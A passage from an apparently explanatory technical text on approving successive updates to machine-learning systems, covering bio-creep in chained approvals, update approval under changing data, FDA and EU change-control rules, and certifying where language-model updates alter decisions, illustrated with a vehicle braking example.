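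Yang and colleagues' stages apply to the same case, such as successive stock levels for one planning period, not to new data over time. Their result still supports the rule that engineers can share one calibration set among several decisions between refits, but should use fresh data after each refit.

### How a system can decline through updates that all pass

An error budget limits how many tests give the wrong answer, but a system can still deteriorate without any wrong answers if each test allows a small loss.

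Drug trials often test for non-inferiority, meaning that a new drug is at most slightly worse than the existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the previous one, many small losses can add up. Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep", and *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it.

In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed a series of updates to a diagnostic program. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity (the share of ill patients the program detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and worsened the other by no more than five percentage points. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two consecutive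 updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates over 200 time steps. Specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9% and sensitivity from 78.8% to 71.5%. When updates had to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, specificity ended at 78.1% and sensitivity at 77.8%.

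Comparing updates only with the original version isn't enough either. In a second simulation, the proposed models first improved and then alternately got worse and better. The original had a sensitivity and specificity of about 70%. A rule that compared updates only with the original approved more than 40 of them and ended at 74.9% on both measures, because it let worse models replace better ones. A rule that compared updates with all approved versions ended at 79.9%. An update therefore has to meet a fixed standard and also perform about as well as the version it replaces, or better.

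The vehicle's miss rate is already partly protected, because the engineers certify each threshold against the same 10% limit. But its error bound could grow. If the engineers accept any recalibration that widens the bound by at most 5%, ten recalibrations could widen it from 0.8 to 1.3 metres, and the vehicle would brake earlier after each one. A fixed maximum width would prevent this.

Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps, not over the program's lifetime. Over 200 steps, this could still permit two or three bad approvals. They found that a lifetime limit would slow good updates too much. They suggest that experts review the system thoroughly every few years.

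Their method also assumes that a model that performs better now will keep performing better. An update can pass because it suits current conditions, then do badly when they change. In a simulation where the ranking of models kept changing, sensitivity and specificity ended at 63% with the method, compared with 77% when the original model was left in place.

### Approving updates while the data change

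*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this weakness by letting the system withhold its prediction for a fixed loss. The method runs several approval rules side by side, from approving every update immediately to always withholding the prediction. After each batch of labelled data, it multiplies each rule's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ sets the speed of learning, so rules with large losses soon have little influence.

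If the data change by a limited amount at each step, the average loss stays below the loss for withholding a prediction plus a chosen margin. Always withholding gives a constant loss, so the method can move towards that rule when every model does badly. In the simulations the margin was 60% of the loss for withholding, which makes the guarantee rather loose. Like the guarantees for continually changing data, it covers only the average over time. An operator also has to know how fast the data can change.

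In four simulations, the version with twelve rules did at least as well as the best of four fixed rules, and the best fixed rule varied between simulations. On ten years of intensive-care records, the loss of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update reduced the average loss to 0.075, and Feng's method reached about 0.08 without the risk of approving every update. The original model was still fairly good after ten years, so this was a mild test.

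The drawback of withholding a prediction is that the vehicle has to use its fallback, which may be to park or to have a person drive.

### What regulators ask of planned updates

When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved medical software only in a fixed form, and updates needed a separate review. In 2019 the agency proposed that manufacturers describe their expected changes in advance, together with a protocol for checking them. Once the agency had approved both, the manufacturer could make those changes without further review.

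The current form of this idea is the predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan is optional, and changes outside it may need a new submission. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, systems that continue to learn need no new assessment for changes that the original assessment covered.

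In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) point out that such rules assume there is evidence that an update changed only what its developer declared. They propose a test for language models. Before training, the developer commits to a region of inputs where behaviour may change. After training, the operator runs the old and new models on the same traffic and counts how many decisions differ outside that region. The operator doesn't need to know the correct answers, and an anytime-valid bound can certify the result.

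Most of the tested updates would have failed. When an update was meant for one subject or one policy, only 7% to 36% of the decisions it changed were inside the declared region. Accuracy figures can hide this. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions outside its region, even though accuracy there rose by 1.1 points. Training the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on unlabelled inputs reduced changes outside the region enough to certify a 5% limit with a few hundred to a few thousand examples. The method worked for multiple-choice decisions but not for open-ended chat, where merely processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses.

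The changes these certificates allow also add up over successive updates. If each certificate allows 5% of decisions outside its region to change, the bound on the total change reaches 100% after twenty updates. Comparing the latest model directly with the original would avoid this accumulation, as it does when accuracy declines slowly.

The vehicle's engineers could use such a comparison after retraining the network for snow. They would declare snow the region of change and run both networks on new clear-weather images. If at most 1% of the estimates move by more than 10 centimetres, the new network can use the old clear-weather threshold plus 10 centimetres, and its miss rate will be at most one percentage point higher than the old network's. With these two allowances, the old clear-weather guarantee carries over to the new network without new distance measurements, provided that clear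 weather has not changed.
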